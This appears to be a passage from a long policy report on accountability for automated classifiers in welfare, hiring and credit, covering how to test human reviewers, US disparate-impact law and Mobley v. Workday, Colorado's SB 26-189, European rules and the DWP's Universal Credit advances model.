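The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* replies that oversight sometimes works and that the law should require tests to find out when. Walter (2023) similarly recommends relying on human monitors only where they have been proven to prevent harm. Green also wants evidence before an agency relies on reviewers, so the remaining dispute is about how much a successful test would justify.

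The Northampton trial is a better challenge to Green's first claim. Supervisors kept their discretion, and the score appeared to improve their decisions. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that racial disparities widened. The trial doesn't answer Green's second claim, because other agencies can still use untested review as an excuse.

Green's pessimism also seems to apply less to checking facts than to judging forecasts. Green argues that overseers have an impossible task because they must judge a system that predicts better than they do. That describes a judge who has to guess whether a defendant will reoffend. But a welfare officer who checks a claim against the employer's records can be right however good the model is. Agencies should therefore be more willing to rely on review when the reviewer can look up the answer.

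### Measuring whether review works

In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that when fraud examiners rely too much on a score, it is a predictable response to pressure, not a personal failing. Ugale wants agencies to treat this as a design problem and to study how staff actually use the tools. To do that, an agency needs to know what share of justified flags its reviewers uphold, and what share of mistaken ones.

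Ordinary records don't contain this information, because nobody knows which flags were mistaken. The agency can find out by mixing old, settled cases into the reviewers' work without telling them which ones they are, and making sure that decisions on these test cases don't affect anyone. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the agency plants 100 justified flags and 100 mistaken ones, which takes reviewers about 67 hours. They uphold 95 of the justified flags and 40 of the mistaken ones, a ratio of 2.4. If they treat real flags the same way, about 44% of the flags they uphold are justified. With only 100 mistaken flags in the test, the true figure could range from roughly 38% to 51%. A test of this size can assess a team, but ten cases per person would be too few to assess individual reviewers well.

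Planted cases have to be as hard as real ones, or the results will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. An accidental fault in a system already in use can provide a more realistic test. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical error caused the child welfare model to show staff some wrong risk scores, and Green cites an evaluation that found staff were able to override many of them. An agency can't ethically create such a test on purpose, because it would have to show staff false scores about real children.

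The agency can safely use real cases to check whether flags sway its reviewers. It draws a random sample of files, and a second person decides each one without seeing the score, the flag or the first decision. Reviewing 5% of the 6,500 flags again would take about 108 hours. If the first reviewers upheld 91% of the sampled flags but the second would have upheld only 40%, the flag probably swayed the first group. Adding some unflagged files keeps the second reviewers from assuming that every file is suspicious, and may turn up claims that the model missed.

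Reviewers sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior workers on a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even when the risk score and other case details were similar. The agency should therefore assign second reviewers at random and have someone gather new evidence on the files where the two reviewers disagree.

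#### Overrides by group

A model can pass a bias audit and still lead to unequal decisions after review. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in each of two groups. If reviewers clear 80% of the mistaken flags in one group and 40% in the other, 1% of honest claimants in the first group still face an investigation, compared with 3% in the second. An auditor has to test the final decisions as well as the model's output to detect this difference.

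Comparing override rates between groups can mislead. Suppose reviewers clear half of all mistaken flags and no justified ones, whatever the claimant's group. If 80% of flags are mistaken in one group and 60% in the other, the override rates will be 40% and 30%, even though the reviewers treat both groups alike. The agency should instead compare how reviewers handle each group in planted cases or second reviews, where it has a better idea which flags were mistaken.

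### Changing how people review

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the score protects their independence. Green cites evidence that this can improve decisions, and *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* reports that deciding first produced the smallest racial disparity of the designs in Green and Chen's second experiment, though it didn't remove the disparity. But in Douglas County, teams that decided first almost never changed their minds after seeing the score, so the model had hardly any effect.

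An agency could reduce this problem by having reviewers record a provisional view privately, and by requiring a second look only when the score differs sharply from that view. It could also hide middling scores, which the Douglas County workers ignored anyway. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* tested a more elaborate version, in which a program is trained to give advice only when it is likely to help. Participants using this program made fewer false positive predictions for Black defendants than the risk model alone, but more false negative ones.

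Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. This can discourage careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to agree with the system than to overrule it. A reviewer with 20 minutes per file and a form to fill in for each cleared flag will be tempted to uphold doubtful flags. Requiring a short reason for both upholding and clearing a flag, with some evidence other than the score, would be fairer.

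Written reasons are useful only if someone reads them. A manager who had read the Douglas County workers' reasons could have told them that the model didn't use parents' criminal records. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of help, including clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, so an employer that wants staff to overturn discriminatory results has to tell them so.

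To test whether a new design helps, the agency can randomly assign cases to the model alone, reviewers without the score, or reviewers with it, and then check the same kinds of evidence in all three groups. Where it would be wrong to let the model decide alone, the agency can record what the model would have done and have a person decide. If reviewers with the score do no better than the model alone, as happened in *Disparate Interactions*, the agency should stop citing review as a safeguard until it has fixed the problem. It might start by giving reviewers information that the model doesn't have.

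## Who is legally responsible

Four parties usually contribute to a classifier's decision, and each controls something the others can't see. A developer trains the model, a vendor sells it, a deployer decides to use it and sets the threshold, and an official or manager signs the result. One company may fill two of these roles.

| | Controls | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Target, labels and inputs | The people the model will later judge |
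| **Vendor** | Versions, default settings and instructions | Customers' final decisions |
| **Deployer** | Whether to use the model, and at what threshold | Training data and labels |
| **Official** | The individual case | Anything beyond the file and the score |

Suppose a developer trains a hiring model on data about a retailer's staff, and a vendor sells the model to a hospital. The hospital keeps the default cutoff score, and a recruiter rejects every applicant who scores below it. If the model screens out older nurses, the developer can say it never built the model for nurses, the vendor can say it rejected nobody, the hospital can say it relied on an expert product, and the recruiter can say the hospital's policy left no choice. All four statements may be true, so the nurses need a law that holds someone responsible even when they are.

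### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

In the United States, claims of unintended discrimination have mostly relied on disparate impact law, because it doesn't require proof of intent. A disparate impact case under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, has three steps.

First, the applicants have to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. Suppose an employer's screening model recommends 300 of 2,000 Black applicants (15%) and 750 of 3,000 white applicants (25%). The impact ratio is 0.6 and the *z*-score is 8.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If nobody can separate the parts of an employer's process for analysis, the applicants can challenge the whole process under the statute.

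The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might show that, among people it hired, those with higher scores performed better. The applicants can reply that performance was measured only by managers' ratings, which may reflect the managers' prejudices.

Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can win at the third step by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. For example, their expert might retrain the model without counting employment gaps. If the new version predicts performance just as well and recommends 400 Black applicants and 650 white ones, it fills the same 1,050 places with an impact ratio of 0.92.

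Age cases are easier for employers to defend, because an employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### What the federal government has changed

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes the order and much of what followed. The order can't repeal a statute, so its effect in each field depends on the doctrine's legal source.

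| Field | Basis for disparate impact | Federal change | Can individuals still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment** | Title VII, whose text has included it since 1991 | In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the employment regulator's guidance on it unconstitutional | Yes |
| **Housing, including mortgages** | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | The order tells agencies to stop enforcing it | Yes |
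| **Other credit** | Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from 21 July 2026 | Courts will have to decide |
| **Federally funded programmes** | Agencies' regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own provision | No, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001 |

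The change in the last row has the most complete effect. Individuals could no longer bring these claims, so enforcement depended on the agencies. Now that the Justice Department's provision is gone, police forces funded by the department no longer face disparate-impact claims under its rules.

In employment, the main loss to applicants is the help of the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, which can investigate an employer and demand records that a rejected applicant has no way to obtain before suing. An applicant who sues without that help has the same legal right as before but much less evidence.

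The government mainly argues that disparate-impact liability itself encourages discrimination. A company that may be sued whenever its results differ by race has a reason to adjust those results by race. The administration believes such adjustments violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Office of Legal Counsel also concluded in June 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as worded, does not create disparate-impact liability at all.

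Critics reply that unequal results alone don't make a company liable, because it can keep any practice it can justify. On credit, they can point to Regulation B's commentary, which stated for decades that Congress intended an effects test like the one in *Griggs*. Federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the bureau's rule doesn't settle the question for them. Banks and colleagues also argue that disparate impact is the main legal framework that can address unequal results from AI, since these often arise without intent to discriminate or the use of racial categories.

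The government is right that closing a gap may cost a company less than defending it in court, even if the company would win. But abolishing the doctrine would also protect a company whose model excludes people for no good reason, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did. Clearer standards at the second step for what evidence justifies a gap would reduce the pressure to balance numbers while still letting people challenge unjustified exclusions.

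Banks and colleagues worry more about the Supreme Court than about the administration, because a later president can reverse an executive order. The Court has increasingly read the Constitution as requiring the government to ignore race. If it takes that reading far enough, it could strike down laws that require, or even permit, companies to respond to racial disparities. A lender that compares several models' results by race and picks the least discriminatory model would then take a legal risk.

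Several states have their own versions of the doctrine. The lawsuit described below includes a claim under California's employment law, and an amendment to Illinois's Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. The executive order also directs officials to examine whether federal law overrides such state protections. For now, a national employer that drops its disparity tests because the federal government has lost interest in the doctrine could still face a claim in California or Illinois.

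### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case concerns whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected for all of them, often outside business hours and once in less than an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability.

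According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley argued that Workday was liable as the employers' "agent", not as his prospective employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claims proceed. This reasoning matters because employers could otherwise escape the law by handing their screening to a vendor, with neither liable for the result.

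The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing its own guidance on software and adverse impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency later deleted this guidance.

In May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a collective action against Workday over alleged age discrimination, so other applicants could learn of the case and join it. Under the order, Workday could later present evidence that the members were not in similar situations and ask the court to break up the group. More than 15,000 people have joined.

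#### The fight over evidence

In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled on what Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a commentary from the law firm Duane Morris, report three results:

- Workday could keep its bias tests secret. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege.
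- Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some of the customers that the applicants had subpoenaed replied that the applicants should ask Workday.
- Workday did have to produce its own workforce reports and documents on federal contracting. It uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these could show what it knew about disparities.

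The second result is a clear example of responsibility going unassigned. The vendor had the model, the employers had the outcomes, and each referred the applicants to the other. The judge could only encourage the parties to reach an agreement.

#### The vendor's own conduct

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability depended on its customers' liability, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own actions on an employer's behalf. Because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, the law could apply even to people who lived and sought work elsewhere.

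Lin also allowed one applicant to argue that the software may use medical leave or signs of treatment as proxies for disability. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans only because the applicant had not asked permission to add it.

In the latest ruling, in early July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier decision that allowed job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Courts have disagreed about whether applicants, or only employees, can bring such claims under that law, so a later appeal could still remove the age claim.

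#### What the court decides next

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features from different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters make the decisions.

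Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age collective. In their declarations, applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to assume that every member was scored, but it is weak evidence that the features did no harm, because most applications fail with or without them. If employers without the features rejected 90% of older applicants and those with them rejected 95%, the declarations would look much the same, even though an older applicant's chance of success would have halved.

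The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. These gaps are a serious weakness in an age discrimination case. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that opaque models make civil rights law easier to enforce, whereas most legal scholars have thought they make it harder. The paper notes that human judgement was always a black box, and that courts developed disparate impact doctrine to judge such decisions by their results.

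They rely on three properties of algorithms. First, a model applies the same criteria consistently to everyone, whereas a manager may judge two identical CVs differently at different times of day. Second, a model's results can be replicated, so an expert can change an input and run it again. Third, a model is "flat": it is a single process, without the mixture of mood, habit and office culture that makes a person's decision hard to analyse.

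*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) shows why this could matter. About 1.5 million women alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, but the Supreme Court found no common practice connecting their claims, because thousands of managers had made their own choices. In *Mobley*, by contrast, the court described the use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler also argue that opacity hurts the defence at the second step, because a company that can't explain its model will struggle to prove that the model is necessary.

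The pymetrics study supports their main point because the researchers could find out how other employers' models would have scored the same applicants, which nobody could do with the human recruiters of 156 employers.

The study also shows that "flat" is too simple a description, because the positions used different models and pooling their results hid the disparities. Workday's latest filings use this kind of variety as a defence, since three features with hundreds of configurations may not be one policy. The more each customer can change the software, the less it resembles Duke Power's fixed requirements and the more it resembles the discretion of Wal-Mart's thousands of managers.

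The argument about opacity is the weakest of the three. An employer can show that a test predicts performance by comparing scores with results on the job, without explaining how the test works, and machine learning is designed to find such correlations. At the second step, an opaque model with good validation data may therefore be easier to defend than a manager's hunch. The applicants would do better to challenge what the model was trained to predict, for example by showing that it predicts who pleased past managers rather than who did good work.

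Kim and Eisler accept that few cases have succeeded, but they attribute this to missing information rather than inadequate law. Applicants often don't know that a model assessed them, and they see only their own result, not the selection rates for each group. One of the few successes they cite is the EEOC's $365,000 settlement in 2023 with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The software used a written age rule, which is much easier to prove than a pattern in a trained model.

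But the distinction between information and law doesn't hold in *Mobley*, because legal rules restricted access to the information. The bias tests and applicant data existed, but one rule kept the tests secret and another meant that the vendor didn't have to supply the data. Kim and Eisler call such obstacles secondary, yet in *Mobley*, the most advanced case of this kind, these obstacles determined what the expert could analyse. A fairer conclusion is that a model makes discrimination easier to prove for someone who can get the model or its results, but harder for everyone else to notice.

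They propose three reforms to close that gap. Civil rights groups could test a system with fictitious applicants and sue over the results, as they have long done with landlords. The law could require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report outcomes by group. It could also give regulators a right to those totals without seeing the source code.

Reporting requirements would probably help most, because disparate impact depends on who actually applies, and paired tests, including those that use fictitious applicants, can't show that. But a reporting rule can achieve little if employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows.

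### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", with impact assessments and a risk-management programme. The legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026. The AI company x.AI then challenged the law in federal court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a court blocked enforcement on 27 April.

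Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored it, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law was "pretty aggressive". The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. Ranking or scoring people counts if the result affects the outcome. The main duties follow the order in which a person meets the system:

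1. **Notice.** The deployer tells people beforehand that it uses such technology. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. **Explanation.** Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer describes the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It also explains how to find out which system and what kinds of personal data it used.
3. **Correction.** The person can have false personal data corrected, but the law doesn't require the deployer to correct a score or prediction.
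4. **Human review.** The person can ask for the decision to be reconsidered, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The definition of human review is usefully stricter than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act in requiring the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. But the affected person has to ask for the review, and a company with 50,000 rejected applicants may argue that reviewing even a tenth of them is not commercially reasonable.

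#### What the new law leaves out

Under SB 26-189, a deployer no longer has to look for discrimination. Suppose a lender's model refuses twice as many creditworthy Black applicants as white ones. The lender could comply fully with the law, sending every notice on time and correcting every wrong address. Each applicant would learn only about their own refusal, so none would see the pattern.

Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim. The notices may also help with Kim and Eisler's first barrier, because rejected applicants will at least know that a model was involved.

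The exceptions are broad. Fraud prevention doesn't count as a covered decision, so models like Rotterdam's could fall outside the law. Most insurers and health-care organisations follow other rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year and assumed it would take two days of work a week.

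#### How Colorado divides the blame

Under SB 26-189, both the developer and the deployer of an automated system can be liable in a discrimination case under state law, and the court divides fault between them. If the court awards a claimant $90,000 and finds an employer that deployed the system two-thirds at fault, the employer's share is $60,000 and the developer's is $30,000.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. In the earlier example, the vendor that sold a retail model to a hospital would probably share liability, because it contracted for that use. If the hospital had bought the model for its gift shop and then used it on nurses without telling the vendor, the hospital alone would be liable. This rule gives developers a reason to state clearly what a model is for, but also to define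 the intended use so narrowly that few customers stay within it.

The law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. Otherwise, a large vendor could require small employers to cover its losses and would have less reason to fix the model.

### Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

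The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word seemed to exempt credit agencies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but argued that the lender made the decision.

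The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges worried that if they accepted SCHUFA's argument, only the lender would owe an explanation, and it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

This is close to what Lin decided about Workday under California law. In both cases, a company that produces a score can be directly responsible for its own part in a decision, even though another company issues the decision. The European test is weak because it depends on how each lender usually uses the score. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another, and SCHUFA may not know which.

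European discrimination law also differs from American privilege rules in that opacity can count against the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a claimant shows that women earn less on average than men, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

#### The AI Act

The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Its high-risk list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and eligibility for public benefits. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

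| Provider (usually the developer) | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Examine training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Write technical documentation and instructions | Monitor the system and report serious problems |
| Design the system to record events automatically | Keep those logs for at least six months |
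| Assess conformity with the Act before selling the system | Tell people that the system is helping to decide about them |

Before first using a system, public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The supplier of a system and the organization that uses it are both responsible for human oversight.

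The Act treats the hospital in the earlier example as a provider. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. It can't then blame the original developer for failing to test a use the developer never planned.

Providers mostly assess their own compliance, however, and the Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups. A provider could examine its data, record a disparity, judge it acceptable and sell the system. Whether the disparity was lawful would still depend on discrimination law. The Act also generally doesn't apply to systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design changes significantly, so the delay gives vendors another 16 months to release systems under the old rules.

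### Responsibility inside an organisation

A statute can make a bank liable without specifying what its staff must do, and American bank regulators have tried to fill this gap. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that became the usual starting point for managing model risk, meaning the losses and other harm that come from wrong or misused models. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and assign clear roles for owning, controlling and checking them. Banks still had these responsibilities when they bought a model from a vendor.

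The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge," meaning critical examination by people competent enough to find a model's faults, independent enough to report them, and influential enough to have them fixed. Validators check whether the design makes sense, whether the model still works as conditions change, and whether its forecasts match outcomes.

Such a validation can still miss discrimination. The hospital model that predicted costs would have done well on the third check because its forecasts were accurate. A bank or hospital therefore has to tell its validators to question the choice of target and to compare results by group, and give them the data to do so.

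Every classifier should have a named owner who can switch it off. In many organisations the data team maintains the code, the business unit controls the budget and the legal department handles complaints, so none of them can stop the system alone. The owner should sign for the classifier's target, its threshold and the accepted gap between groups. It is then fair to hold an official who signs individual decisions responsible for the evidence in the file, but not for a threshold that someone else chose.

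The owner's records should let an outsider reconstruct any decision: the model version, its inputs, the score, the threshold in force, and what the reviewer did. A lender that retrains its model every month and keeps only the latest version can't later tell a court why it refused someone a loan in March. SB 26-189 requires deployers to keep the records they need to show compliance for at least three years after a decision.

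The *Mobley* ruling on privilege gives companies a reason to keep their bias tests confidential. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct the tests so that the results stay privileged. The advice makes sense for a company that fears a lawsuit, but it can prevent engineers from learning about a disparity they could reduce. The privilege also depended on Workday's statement that it ran the tests to get legal advice, not for business purposes. A company that wants to use its tests to repair a model, satisfy a regulator or reassure customers should expect to have to show them to a court. It could run an ordinary validation that it is prepared to disclose, and separately ask its lawyers what the results mean for its liability.

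## Monitoring, appeals and withdrawal

A classifier that passed its audit can go wrong later even if nobody modifies it, because the people it scores and the rules they live under change, and staff get used to it. Its owner therefore needs regular performance figures, a limit for each figure, and the power to switch the classifier off.

### What to record

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
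|---|---|---|
| **Flags and final decisions, by group** | A sudden rise for one group | Whether the flags were justified |
| **Errors among checked cases, by group** | A falling share of justified flags | Everyone whom nobody checked |
| **Scores and inputs of everyone scored** | A new kind of applicant, or a broken data feed | Whether a score still means what it used to |
| **Overrides, with reasons** | A fault that staff keep correcting, or staff who have stopped looking | Cases where staff and model make the same mistake |
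| **Appeals and their results** | Facts that only the affected person knew | Wronged people who never appeal |
| **A standing random sample** | The true error rate, including among unflagged cases | Small changes in small groups |

A standing random sample is a fixed number of cases that staff check every month, regardless of the model's score. Without it, the other records are hard to interpret. For example, if flags on one group double, only the sample can show whether violations have really risen or the model is faulty.

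Banks often watch for changes in their applicants with the population stability index. The analyst divides the scores into bands, compares each band's share of applicants now with its share at launch, and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose 70% of applicants had low scores at launch, 20% had middling ones and 10% had high ones, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The population stability index is 0.047, which is stable by the usual rule of thumb (below 0.1). But if the lender refuses everyone in the top band, its refusal rate has risen by half, from 10% to 15%. The owner should monitor the refusal rate directly, both overall and for each group.

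A model's flags can also become less accurate while its scores look normal. In the earlier welfare example, 2% of claims contained errors and about 25% of flags were justified. If successful fraud prevention lowers the share of claims with errors to 1%, the same model will make 800 justified flags and 4,950 mistaken ones per 100,000 claims, so only 14% of its flags will be justified.

### A feedback loop between two districts

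Suppose 10% of claims are wrong in both the North and the South district. The agency can make 100 checks a month, and because of an old suspicion about the North, it makes 60 there and 40 in the South. It finds six wrong claims in the North and four in the South. It then divides the next month's checks in proportion to these findings, so it again makes 60 and 40 and finds six and four. The split will repeat indefinitely, and each month's findings will seem to confirm that the North is riskier.

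If *a* is the North's share of the checks, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the true rates in the North and the South, the North's share next month is

*ar*₁ / (*ar*₁ + (1 − *a*)*r*₂).

When the rates are equal, they cancel out and leave *a*, so the split depends only on where it started. Even a slight difference between the rates keeps the split from settling at a sensible level. If the true rate is 10% in the North and 11% in the South, the North's share of checks falls from 60% to 32% after one year and 13% after two, although its claims are nearly as likely to be wrong as the South's.

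These are averages. With about ten findings a month, chance alone will typically move the split by around 15 percentage points. Eventually one district will have a month without findings, and after that it will get no more checks.

If an agency sends all its checks to the "riskier" district, the North, it might find ten wrong claims there and none in the South. The South's mistakes would be missing from its data because it checked no claims in the South.

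The agency can avoid the first trap by comparing findings per check, which are 10% in both districts (6 in 60 and 4 in 40). This works only while both districts get some checks, so the agency also needs the random sample. If it sets aside 20 of its 100 monthly checks for this and splits them equally, it will have 120 random checks from each district after a year. That is just about enough to detect that one district's rate is twice the other's, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

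### Deciding in advance when to stop

Conditions for stopping a model are easier to agree on before launch, because by the time a problem appears, the organisation has paid for the model, staff depend on it and a manager has promised savings. Each condition needs a measure, a limit, a minimum sample and the name of the person who has to act.

The limit can come from the costs. In the earlier example, an investigation costs €100 and each wrong claim stopped saves €500. Suppose the agency also values the harm to a wrongly flagged person at €20. If *P* is the share of flags that are justified, the system breaks even when

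500*P* = 100 + 20(1 − *P*),

which gives *P* = 23%. The model clears this limit at launch, with 25%, and fails it once the share of wrong claims has halved. A second condition might limit the gap between groups, for instance by requiring that no group's false positive rate exceed another's by more than a quarter.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. With a monthly test at the conventional 5% level, a sound model has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. The agency could check extra random cases after a first failure and stop the model if it fails again on the new data. This would stop a sound model in about 3% of years. Some events should stop the model immediately, such as a broken data feed or a court ruling against the rule it applies.

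Missing figures should also count as a failure. Otherwise, an agency that stops measuring can keep its model indefinitely. An expiry date has a similar effect, because someone then has to justify keeping the model.

The withdrawal plan should specify what will replace the model. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers it knew were biased, while the Swedish agency expected data from employers to make its risk profile unnecessary. The plan should also cover people the model has already flagged, since switching it off doesn't refund wrongly collected debts.

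### The Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a trained model of this kind. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model gives these requests a risk score, and staff review those with high scores. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025.

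Ministers had refused to publish the results of early trials because fraudsters could use them, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) changed course after Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised it for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, as reported in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP's resulting fairness analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes two good precautions: reviewers don't see the score or learn that the model selected a case, and they also get a random sample of requests that it rated low-risk.

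The analysis compares how often the model referred each group's requests to staff, and how often staff then refused the advance. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16–24** | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| **Aged 25–34** | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
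| **Aged 45–54** | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| **Aged 55–65** | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| **Aged 66 or over** | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| **Non-UK nationals** | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| **Couples** | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| **Reported an illness** | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for people over 65 is less serious than the result for ages 55 to 65, because people over 65 made only 0.1% of the requests. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and it was right just over half as often as it was for the younger group.

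If a group's referrals are no more accurate than the comparison group's, its rate of mistaken referrals per request must be higher by at least the factor in the third column. Non-UK nationals were therefore at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be wrongly referred. The department replies that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so false requests can resemble honest ones from a particular group. That may explain the mistakes, but honest members of the group are still wrongly referred.

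The department considers it a good sign when both figures for a group are on the same side of 1, so it counts the result for couples as good. But the model referred couples nearly as often as single people, and its referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often. If 20% of referrals of single people were correct (an invented figure), only 5% of referrals of couples would be, and a couple's request would be as likely as a single person's to be wrongly referred.

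The analysis covered only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered the department's equality questions. An internal analysis from February 2024 had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running. It calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25, but the analysis doesn't set a ratio at which the department would have to stop using the model, so it responded even to a ratio of 49 only by promising to retrain the model.

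It also argues that the model does honest people little harm, because those whom staff approved waited a median of one day longer for their money, but a median does not show how long the slowest cases took. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that the department used to suspend Universal Credit claims its technology had flagged, and that a senior official, Neil Couling, told MPs it had stopped doing so routinely after complaints. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told Big Issue that suspensions by the department's review team can last for months.

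#### What the department has told Parliament

The department says the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection. That could mean 29% of its referrals are correct, compared with 10% of random ones, or 2.9% compared with 1%. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, gave some absolute figures in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*. Staff had rejected about 7,000 of the requests the model referred over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million.

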